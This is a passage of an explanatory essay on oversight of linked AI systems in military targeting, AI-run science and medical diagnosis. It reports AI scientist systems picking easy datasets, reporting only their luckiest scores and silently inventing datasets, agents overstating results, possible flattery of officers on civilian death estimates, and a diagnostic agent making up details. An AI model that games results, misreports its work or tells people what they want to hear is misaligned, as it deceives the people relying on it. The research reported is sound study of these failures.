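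None of this reached the people who planned the strike. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding still labelled the school a military target when Central Command, the headquarters running the war, received it. Staff there entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

Some users expected Maven to flag old records and contradictions, though Torpey says it is unclear why. That expectation may have done as much damage as any fault in the software. An officer who thinks the software has checked the age of a record is probably less likely to check it than one who knows that nobody has.

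Other safeguards had weakened. Maven had cut the time needed to build a target list from hours to minutes, and the pace of the opening attack left less time for extra confirmation. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. The Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report, adds that many officers are responsible for verifying target data but sometimes don't do so in the opening days of a war.

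Palantir told Bloomberg that there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. People familiar with its contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. Maven may have worked as designed in February, but its users were counting on a check that the design did not include.

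Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who hold people responsible. It points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent satellite photographs with older ones. This is a fair defence of the software's ranking, which can only be as good as the records behind it, but it also describes a cascading failure.

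The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* stresses that the analyst's note went unseen because two systems did not communicate. The strike therefore doesn't simply show that linking systems is dangerous. If these two had been linked, the 2019 warning might have reached the planners, but someone would still have had to notice it among everything else that Maven displays.

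It is also unclear whether Claude had any part in the strike. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). He plausibly did not know, because Anthropic's model runs inside another company's software on the military's classified networks. His answer also means that the developer of one component could not say whether that component had contributed to a disaster.

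The Pentagon has not published its findings. KEYT, a US television station, reported that investigators had submitted them to Central Command in April, and that an official blamed the delay on failures that went back years and involved several layers. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The findings were still secret when O'Connor's article appeared, more than three weeks after the elections.

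A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, and had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. The duty to verify a target applies whether or not software recommended it.

### The people who join the systems together

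Someone needed to tell Maven's users that it did not check the age of its records. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) calls the people who do this kind of job integrators. Developers build an AI system and users act on its output, while integrators fit the system into an organisation's existing software and procedures. They have to tell developers how people will use the system, and make sure that users can interpret and question its output. People rarely notice integrators who do this well, and when something goes wrong, they usually blame a design fault or user error and overlook the integrators' role.

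Integrators have to understand both developers, who often know little about military affairs or the law on using force, and senior officers and politicians, who often have little technical training. Müller and colleagues argue that universities offer almost no preparation for working between the two groups. An engineer hired as an integrator may therefore understand the software but not the decisions it will affect. If another company built the model, the engineer may not fully understand the software either.

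The paper compares users, developers and integrators on ten areas of responsibility, based on its authors' experience working with technical experts. It rates users lowest on handling and interpreting the system's outputs. It rates developers lowest on questions such as whether they should supply the AI at all, and both developers and integrators lowest on planning for a failure. These ratings are informed opinions rather than measurements, but they suggest why a problem can go unaddressed even when each group is competent at its own work.

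Sound components can also fail because of how people use them. Müller and colleagues give the example of Japanese naval codes in 1942. Operators kept reusing the same codewords for places, which helped American codebreakers work out that Japan planned to attack Midway. Better training might have prevented this without any change to the codes.

An integrator also needs enough standing to be heard. One on a temporary contract may be reluctant to tell a general that the software isn't ready, and powerful users can overrule integrators or dismiss them. Müller and colleagues recommend mandatory training, minimum standards for the role, and regular discussions between integrators and users.

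Their paper is conceptual and concerns decisions to go to war rather than the choice of individual targets. A government that goes to war can never find out what would have happened if it had not. Targeting gives more feedback, because investigators can often establish what a missile hit. This should make it easier to test whether people have integrated a targeting system well, if someone collects the results.

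### Lavender, Where's Daddy and the Gospel

Integration problems at Minab involved stale data and a check that nobody made, whereas reports about the Israeli military describe people making a check in a few seconds. In 2023 and 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published interviews with anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about three systems used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

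Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Where's Daddy tracks the people Lavender has marked and sends an alert when one of them enters the family home, so the two systems form a chain. The Gospel, which recommends buildings to bomb, is a separate source of targets.

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) recounts the magazine's report that one of its sources spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target Lavender had marked was male. The paper also cites the magazine's report that the system made errors in about 10% of cases, marking some people who had only a loose connection to a militant group and others who had none.

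A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each person can approve 180 people as targets in an hour. If Lavender is wrong about one in ten, 18 of those are errors, and the reviewer catches only the ones who are women. Spending a minute on the same check would hardly help. To catch the other errors, the reviewer would have to examine the evidence that each person was a militant, but Lavender had already reduced that evidence to a name on a list.

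Linking Lavender to Where's Daddy created another opportunity for error. The magazine's sources said the suspect sometimes left home between the alert and the bombing, and nobody checked again. The bomb could then kill his family and not him, even if Lavender had correctly identified him as a militant and Where's Daddy had correctly reported that he had come home.

The Israeli military disputed this account in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. Some officers could have spent 20 seconds on a target despite those directives, so the statement does not fully contradict the magazine's sources. But one officer's account is not enough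 to establish how long most reviews took, and the military has not released records that would resolve the dispute.

Amoroso and colleagues describe two reasons a reviewer may be short of time. Sometimes the situation imposes the deadline, as when a missile is approaching. In Gaza, by their account, commanders created the shortage by expecting people to keep up with the software. One source complained that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Before the war, Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had said publicly that the number of targets had risen from 50 a year to 100 a day.

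Fear of blame can also push reviewers to accept the software's recommendations. An officer who wrongly overrides the software will probably be blamed personally, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. Automation bias may add to this pressure, but even an officer who fully understands the software's weaknesses would face the same incentive.

### Using the time that software saves

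Supporters of these systems can point out that people make terrible targeting mistakes without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US attack on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. The embassy bombing closely resembles Minab, since the embassy had moved a few years earlier and US databases still listed its old address. A system that compared old records with recent images might prevent such errors, and Palantir's new features are meant to do roughly that.

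The volume of data is another argument for automation. In 2022, the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Without software to sort the images, nobody would look at most of them, including those that show civilians. Maven also puts information about civilian populations on the same screen as possible targets. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but offers no figures on wrongly identified targets to support this.

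Gathering data faster could in principle give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Suppose a target takes 100 minutes, split in those proportions, and software cuts the gathering from 97 minutes to seven. The analyst could then spend 93 minutes on analysis instead of three. Or the analyst could handle ten targets in the same 100 minutes, still spending only three minutes analysing each.

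Commanders decide how to use the time the software saves. In the opening attack on Iran, there was reportedly less time for confirmation, which suggests that they used much of the saved time to strike more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who spoke to O'Connor, believes that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. The software can produce a long list of military targets, but it doesn't work out whether striking them all will win the war. If striking them won't win the war, the extra risk to civilians brings little benefit even by the military's own standards.

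Even in a genuine emergency, AI may save less time than it seems to. Amoroso and colleagues consider proposals to use AI to detect nuclear missile launches, where the time from launch to impact is typically under 30 minutes. If the AI raised the alarm four minutes earlier than people would have, but officials needed six minutes to verify it, they would have two minutes less to decide how to respond. Checking is essential because even a very accurate system could produce a rare false alarm that might lead to nuclear war.

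More capable models may bring problems that older targeting software did not have. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a language model might tell officers what they want to hear, for example by playing down expected civilian deaths when a high estimate would hinder the mission. Researchers have seen this tendency in experiments, but the memo cites no case of it in a military operation. An officer would find it hard to detect, since a low estimate looks the same whether or not the evidence supports it.

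### What the record can show

Press reports and official statements are good evidence that armed forces use these chains on a large scale, and that officers can formally approve recommendations with very little checking. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because journalists investigate disasters and officials publicise successes. Neither group has published how many recommendations officers reject, or how many of the rejected ones were wrong.

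Accounts of the same event also tend to share sources. Several articles about Minab repeat the same Bloomberg investigation, so their agreement provides little additional evidence for its findings. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that people without privileged access struggle to identify the exact role of AI in any particular attack, and they treat their own cases as signs of a trend.

Isolating the effect of linking systems together is even harder. The Minab case involved a bad record, old images, a rushed campaign, a depleted civilian-harm team and misplaced faith in Maven. A useful comparison would give similar teams the same target files, some with planted errors, and let only some teams use the linked system. Giving every team the same time per target would separate the effect of the software from the effect of hurrying.

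Militaries could also learn from real operations if they recorded which components contributed to each target, how long people spent reviewing it and what they changed. The US military may not do this. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that a senior US official boasted that AI had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq in February 2024. Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved.

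## Teams of AI agents in scientific research

Scientific research gives a better idea than military targeting of how far people can rely on checking what agents produce when they can't follow the work itself. Scientists can usually test a result again, while an officer who approves a strike may never find out whether the target was the right one.

### How the work passes from one stage to the next

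An AI scientist system takes a research project from an initial prompt to a finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) divides the work into four stages: forming a hypothesis, running experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. Each stage contains smaller steps. Agent Laboratory, an open-source system, searches the literature, makes a plan, prepares data, runs experiments, interprets the results, and writes and revises a report.

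Systems differ in how much they involve people. Carl and Zochi require human experts to approve the idea, the experiments and the write-up before the work goes further. The AI Scientist v2 can produce a paper without human involvement.

An unstated choice by one agent can mislead all the later ones. Suppose a search agent downloads a table of genetic variants, and an analysis agent matches each variant to a gene by its position. Scientists have revised the reference map of the human genome several times, so the same position number can refer to different places in different versions. If the table uses an old version and the analysis agent uses a new one, the program still runs but may assign variants to the wrong genes. The writing agent then explains why those genes might matter, and a reviewing agent that reads only the paper finds it consistent. An Anthropic article on agents in biology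 lists such "implicit conventions" among the things that make the field hard for them.

Better records make such a mistake easier to trace. Anthropic sells a research application that links each figure to the code and conversation behind it, according to *Claude Science (beta)*, the company's product page. A background reviewer flags incorrect citations and numbers that it can't trace to a source. In the genome example, though, the reviewer could trace every number to the wrong table without finding a problem. Someone would still have to think to ask which version of the map the table used.

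### Faults that the finished paper hides

In 2025, several papers that AI scientist systems produced with varying amounts of human help passed peer review at AI conferences. To find out what such papers might conceal, Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 on a new puzzle, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. Each item was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule accepted some rows and rejected others. For example, a rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a program that learned the rule from examples, then report how well it did on test data (examples held back from training).

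| Possible fault | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | Pick four of 20 datasets without knowing how hard each one is | Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list; The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy ones when it could see earlier best scores |
| Training on the test answers | Make 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong, so that an honest program can't score much above 80% or 70% | Neither system did this, but both sometimes used smaller or invented datasets |
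| Choosing a flattering measure | Offer two equally good measures of accuracy that disagree | No sign of deliberate misuse, but some arbitrary choices |
| Reporting only the luckiest result | Swap the test scores of five finished experiments | Both systems favoured high test scores, even when the other scores were poor |

Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, regardless of how the datasets were ordered. This is careless but doesn't make its results look better. The AI Scientist v2 chose easy datasets more often when it had earlier scores to look at (47% of its choices) than when it didn't (18%), which does make its results look better.

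In one run, Agent Laboratory used only part of the test data and scored 71%, where the maximum should have been about 70%. In another, it made up a dataset to save time. Neither of the resulting papers mentioned the change, so a reader would have assumed that the system had followed its instructions.

Choosing which results to report by their test scores is harder to notice, because every reported number can be accurate. Suppose a system tests 20 methods on 1,000 examples each, and every method has a true accuracy of 70%. Chance will typically move each score about 1.4 percentage points up or down. If the scores are independent, the best of the 20 will average about 72.7%. A paper that reports only the best score appears to show an improvement of nearly three points, which would disappear on new data.

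Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for these faults. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, which is close to chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. They recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code for research that AI systems carry out.

That rule is sensible, but at 74% accuracy the auditor still got about one verdict in four wrong, and it had been told which kinds of fault to look for. The experiment did not test whether human reviewers would improve by as much. They might be better than a model at noticing an odd choice, but they would need time to read the logs.

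### Newer agents and real research questions

That study used models that are now old and an invented puzzle rather than a real research problem. Epoch AI, a research group, gave newer models a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). The models had to invent a method for training AI models that worked as well as a recent human-developed method they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

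Both models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. Epoch AI could tell because it knew how much improvement was possible and had the results of the experiments. A manager who commissioned the same research and received only the write-up would have had neither piece of information.

Two even newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they could have invented it.

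In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues used questions from unpublished research. Agents did all the engineering for two of these questions, and the researchers who had worked on them rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate. But their earlier work made these researchers unusually good judges, and an organisation that uses agents to explore something new won't have anyone like that.

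Agents do better on smaller tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates also varied by the kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be useful if its failures are easy to spot. Let *T* be the time a person would need to do a task, *c* the time needed to check the agent's attempt, and *s* the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the person has to start again after a failure, delegating takes *c* + (1 − *s*)*T* on average, so it saves time only when *c* < *sT*. For a three-hour task, the check has to take less than about 83 minutes if the success rate is 46%, and less than 45 minutes if it is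 25%.

This assumes that the check catches every failure. Someone under pressure to save time can easily reduce *c* by reading only the agent's summary, but Epoch AI's findings suggest that they would miss some failures.

### The search for a new enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a much larger study. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that Claude agents had searched DNA databases and found, in viruses that infect bacteria, an enzyme associated with an unusual series of repeats. The resemblance to CRISPR attracted attention because scientists first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. The search used 949 agent sessions and took about 21 hours.

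People immediately disagreed about how much of the finding was Claude's. The announcement said Claude worked from "only high-level direction from our scientists". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), a blog article, compares this with the accompanying technical report, which describes two phases. In the first, the agents searched without human intervention and wrote reports for people to review. In the second, researchers "directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

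These descriptions are compatible if "found" refers only to the first phase. But a search can depend heavily on its first prompt and on which of many reports people follow up. Publishing the prompts and all the reports would let outsiders judge the effect of both.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had not published its findings but had shared some with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story, brought the dispute to wide attention. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used the team's information to train later models. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), he did not allege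 deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained the Claude model behind the finding on any user transcripts, and that its biology team has no access to them. The overlap could also be innocent, since two groups that search the same public databases may well notice the same thing. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that many researchers know about these systems, and Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself.

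However, nobody outside Anthropic can confirm its account of the training data unless Anthropic lets an independent auditor search that data for the Copenhagen team's material. Complete logs of all 949 sessions would not help, because they would show what the agents did during the search, not what the model had learned before it.

Other scientists can check the repeats in the DNA records, whoever noticed them first. But the technical report does not show that the enzyme is active or establish what it does for the virus. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports a biologist's complaint that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out its function. On that view, the agents produced a promising lead that people still have to test in a laboratory.

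### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could, according to the equations, reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. In September 2026, a swarm of roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that it could. Davenport contrasts this swarm with the ten or so agents a person might follow.

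OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in some detail how people steered the work. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it doesn't. When about 100 agents solved the related Euler problem in about 50 hours, people moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model partway through. Later they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to combine the most useful ideas from each group into new prompts. The successful group was among those that received such guidance.

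Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. This seems right, because people chose the problem and decided where to focus, while the agents worked out the mathematics.

The agents took about 88 hours to solve the problem and sent 2.7 million messages, more than eight a second. At ten seconds per message, a person would need 7,500 hours to read them all, or nearly four years of full-time work. The people in charge therefore had to rely on Codex to pick out the ideas that mattered, and they probably wouldn't have noticed if it had overlooked a good one. In mathematics, missing a good idea wastes computing time but doesn't make a finished proof wrong.

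This result also led to a dispute about its origin. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had solved a different version of the Euler problem. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had tackled Navier–Stokes after learning that the two were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI confirmed that a rumour had prompted its effort, but said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before the pair released it.

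OpenAI added that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped to improve its models, but thought this unlikely. De-identified data has names and other personal details removed, which protects people's privacy but not their unpublished ideas, because a mathematical method works just as well without its inventor's name.

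OpenAI offered to show the two mathematicians all its prompts, which is good evidence of what people told the agents. The company also points out that the proofs differ significantly, which counts against copying. But a small hint from training could still have helped without showing up in the prompts or messages. The most direct test would be to repeat the run with a model trained without the disputed data. However, OpenAI put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars" (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026), and nobody else has the model.

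In both of these large runs, the companies could say roughly what people had contributed, but outsiders could not establish what information the models started with. Researchers therefore have good reason to be careful about showing unpublished work to an AI system, even if neither company did anything wrong.

### Proofs that a computer can check

This uncertainty doesn't affect whether the Navier–Stokes proof is correct. After the agents found it, another OpenAI model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, the axioms or something already proved, regardless of who wrote the proof or how many bad ideas they tried first.

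People still have to check that the proof solves the right problem. The official problem allows an outside force to act on the fluid, but the force has to be smooth. If the Lean version had accidentally allowed an infinite force, reaching unlimited speed would be easy, and Lean would still accept the proof. To rule this out, a mathematician has to read the statement and its definitions carefully, but can leave checking the steps of the proof to the computer.

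On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. That leaves nearly 400 for people to check.

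OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus, broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. This cascading failure was easy to contain because mathematicians normally state which earlier results they use, so anyone who finds a mistake can look up what depends on it. A complete Lean proof would have stopped the error earlier, since the computer would have rejected the faulty step.

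The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to a report by the Chinese financial site 金融界, *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The changes included repairs to proofs and corrections to what the manuscripts claimed to prove. The revisions and withdrawals together affected about 2% of the collection. This figure can't be treated as the error rate for the manuscripts without proof code, because nobody can read hundreds of research papers carefully in a few days.

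Agents can do some of the checking that Lean doesn't. In work on the Riemann zeta function, an important object in number theory, Anthropic reports that Claude had sub-agents review its proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. The sub-agents also searched 54 papers to check whether the result was already known. Proving a result again is a much better test than rereading the first proof, but a sub-agent running the same model may make the same mistake. Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate the result, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined it.

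Some mathematicians object that correctness is not enough. The Chinese report describes a statement by a group of professional mathematicians, who called the mass release a show of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. They want a science centred on human understanding. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, shared their statement. A checked proof shows that a theorem is true, but mathematicians often value a proof for ideas they can use elsewhere, and they can't use those ideas until someone understands them.

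Lean can check that a proof is correct, but a correct proof can still fail to credit the people whose ideas it uses, and Lean can't check for that. In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quoted a company spokesperson who took responsibility for "the correctness of these results".

### When checking the result is enough

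Most research results are not theorems, and how they were found often matters. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on more than 3,600 of its 4,000 problems, but that doesn't weaken the proofs it did find. In experimental research, leaving out the failures can make a lucky result look convincing. Suppose agents test 20 useless drugs, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck. The chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A reader who hears only about the success will be misled, even if the agents ran that trial perfectly.

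Logs would show the other 19 trials, but a reader without them could test the successful drug again on new patients. A useless drug would have only a 5% chance of passing a second time, so independent replication can often substitute for knowing how agents reached a result. Replication works only if the new data played no part in choosing what to test, a condition that AI scientist systems violate when they use test scores to pick their experiments.

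A check also has to test the properties people care about. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic describes having Claude design proteins that attach to particular targets. Anthropic included two targets from recent competitions so that Claude could not rely on successful designs it had already seen. A laboratory can test whether such a protein attaches to its target without knowing how Claude designed it. If the protein is meant to become a medicine, that test gives little evidence of whether it is safe, and people would need to run further trials before giving it to anyone.

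Checking the result also comes too late to prevent any damage the agents do while producing it. OpenAI says that it monitored and isolated its agents throughout the Navier–Stokes run. It needed to, because checking the proof would not reveal whether the agents had broken into another company's computers to find it.

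## Linked AI systems in medicine

A doctor can rarely check a diagnosis as thoroughly as a computer can check a proof. Treatment often has to start before anyone knows whether the diagnosis is right, and many illnesses clear up by themselves, so a mistake may never be noticed. That makes it more important to understand how an AI system arrived at its advice.

Medical AI components affect one another in at least three ways. Some developers build several agents into one diagnostic product. Hospitals and insurers use separate tools that read one another's output in patient records and insurance claims. Hospitals also run models that predict which patients will deteriorate, and these models can interfere with one another without exchanging messages, because treating a patient after one model's warning changes the data that the others read.

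### Five doctors played by one model

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which one language model plays all five members of a simulated panel of doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" ranks the three most likely diagnoses, and "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks the tests that would best tell them apart. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, "Dr. Stewardship" vetoes expensive tests that would add little, and "Dr. Checklist" looks for inconsistencies. After a debate, the panel asks the patient a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

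Microsoft tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. A second model had the full case file and revealed a finding only when asked for it. If the published case didn't mention a test, this model made up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. A third model judged the final diagnosis.

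| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 generalist doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors' score is a poor guide to how doctors perform at work. They were not allowed to look anything up or refer patients to specialists, though a generalist would normally refer such cases. They also attempted only the 56 most recent cases, but the AI systems did slightly better on those than on the full set.

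Comparing o3 with and without the panel gives a better measure of the value of linking components. With no spending limit, the panel raised accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but it cut costs by 40%. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 treated the case as a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser first and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel than o3 did.

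None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the test could not show how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who didn't have one.

A newer version, with fairer comparisons, appeared in *Science* in October 2026. The system diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases correctly, against 22% for doctors without reference materials and 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and the internet, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On records from a US emergency department, which are closer to everyday medicine, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

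凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that the comparison again left out the specialists who usually handle the hardest cases. It also notes that much of the improvement came from better underlying models. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that the orchestrator's gains were limited in emergency cases. A hospital might therefore get most of the accuracy from one good model and have fewer handoffs to oversee. The stronger argument for the panel is that it orders fewer unnecessary tests.

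All of this evidence comes from simulated cases, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* stresses that the evidence does not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study in a real hospital, but reports disagree about whether it has started.

### When the panel agrees for bad reasons

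Dr. Challenger exists because a panel can settle on an answer too early. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined how this happens in six medical multi-agent systems. They ran 14,400 cases from standard sets of medical questions, some with images, while an AI auditor checked each step without changing the discussion.

In one case, an agent playing a radiologist correctly identified enlarged fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain. Two other agents classified them as normal, and the system adopted the majority view. It dropped a correct minority view in this way in 5.1% of cases. The rate rose to 17–19% at the decision points in the second and third rounds of discussion, probably in part because harder cases needed more rounds.

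Systems also made the opposite mistake of deferring to a single agent because of its label. In one case, two agents kept to one reading of a pelvic scan, but the system chose another because the agent labelled "Radiology" preferred it. The auditor found this kind of deference in 28.8% of cases. When all the agents run the same model, the labelled agent has a different role but no training that the others lack.

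AI agents can agree on an answer while disagreeing about the reasoning behind it. In one case, three agents chose the same answer to a question about cancer but used incompatible rules for judging how far it had spread. The agent that wrote up their conclusion described this as a difference in terminology. A doctor who read only the conclusion would have seen three specialists in agreement, although at most one could have been reasoning correctly.

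The percentages are rough. Medical experts who reviewed a sample of the auditor's findings rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had flagged. The auditor also counted a case if the problem appeared anywhere in the discussion, even if the final answer was right. But Zhu and colleagues also found that many teams scored lower than a single model that was already doing well. This fits the finding by Kim, Gu and colleagues that teams help least in that situation.

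They recommend showing doctors the vote, the dissenting arguments and any unresolved contradictions. This would have exposed all three mistakes above, provided the doctor had time to read the arguments and look at the scan.

### AMIE and the doctor who signs off

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE, Google's medical research chatbot, that puts a doctor between its three agents and the patient. One agent interviews the patient. Another checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice. The third turns the conversation into a medical note with a proposed diagnosis, a treatment plan and a draft message to the patient.

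A doctor then reads the note on a screen that also shows the full conversation. The doctor can edit the note and the message, send the message, or arrange to speak to the patient instead. The patient receives no diagnosis until the doctor approves it. Showing the doctor the full conversation avoids a weakness of the supplier-contract chain, in which the person at the end saw a payment schedule but not the contract.

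Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Two human comparison groups also worked through each scenario under the same restrictions. One group was made up of doctors in their first years of independent practice, and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a doctor's supervision. The supervising doctors did not know who had conducted each interview.

| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
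|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice during the interview | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct, according to an AI rater | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervisor approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Experts rated the overall result favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

AMIE did well, but the comparison favoured it because doctors don't normally interview patients by text while withholding their opinions, and those in the study had no training in it. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

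The supervising doctors' approval made somebody accountable for the diagnosis, but their edits improved AMIE's list of diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Independent experts also thought that the supervisors had failed to edit the notes appropriately in most cases.

The supervisors consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up. AMIE's diagnoses were usually good to begin with, which left little to improve, and the supervisors may also have edited for reasons the raters did not share, such as making a note shorter. But some of the errors were serious enough to need a careful reader. In one case, AMIE left pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note, then cited the absence of that pain as a reason to think an inflamed gallbladder was unlikely. The note's reasoning was consistent, so a doctor would have had to go back to the conversation to find the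 mistake.

Reviewing a case took about 60% as long as a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study, so a doctor could review five cases in the time needed for three consultations. To save more time, a clinic would have to shorten the notes or accept less careful reading. Doctors who only review notes would also get less practice at interviewing patients, which raises the same question about lost skills as the endoscopy studies.

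### AMIE with real patients

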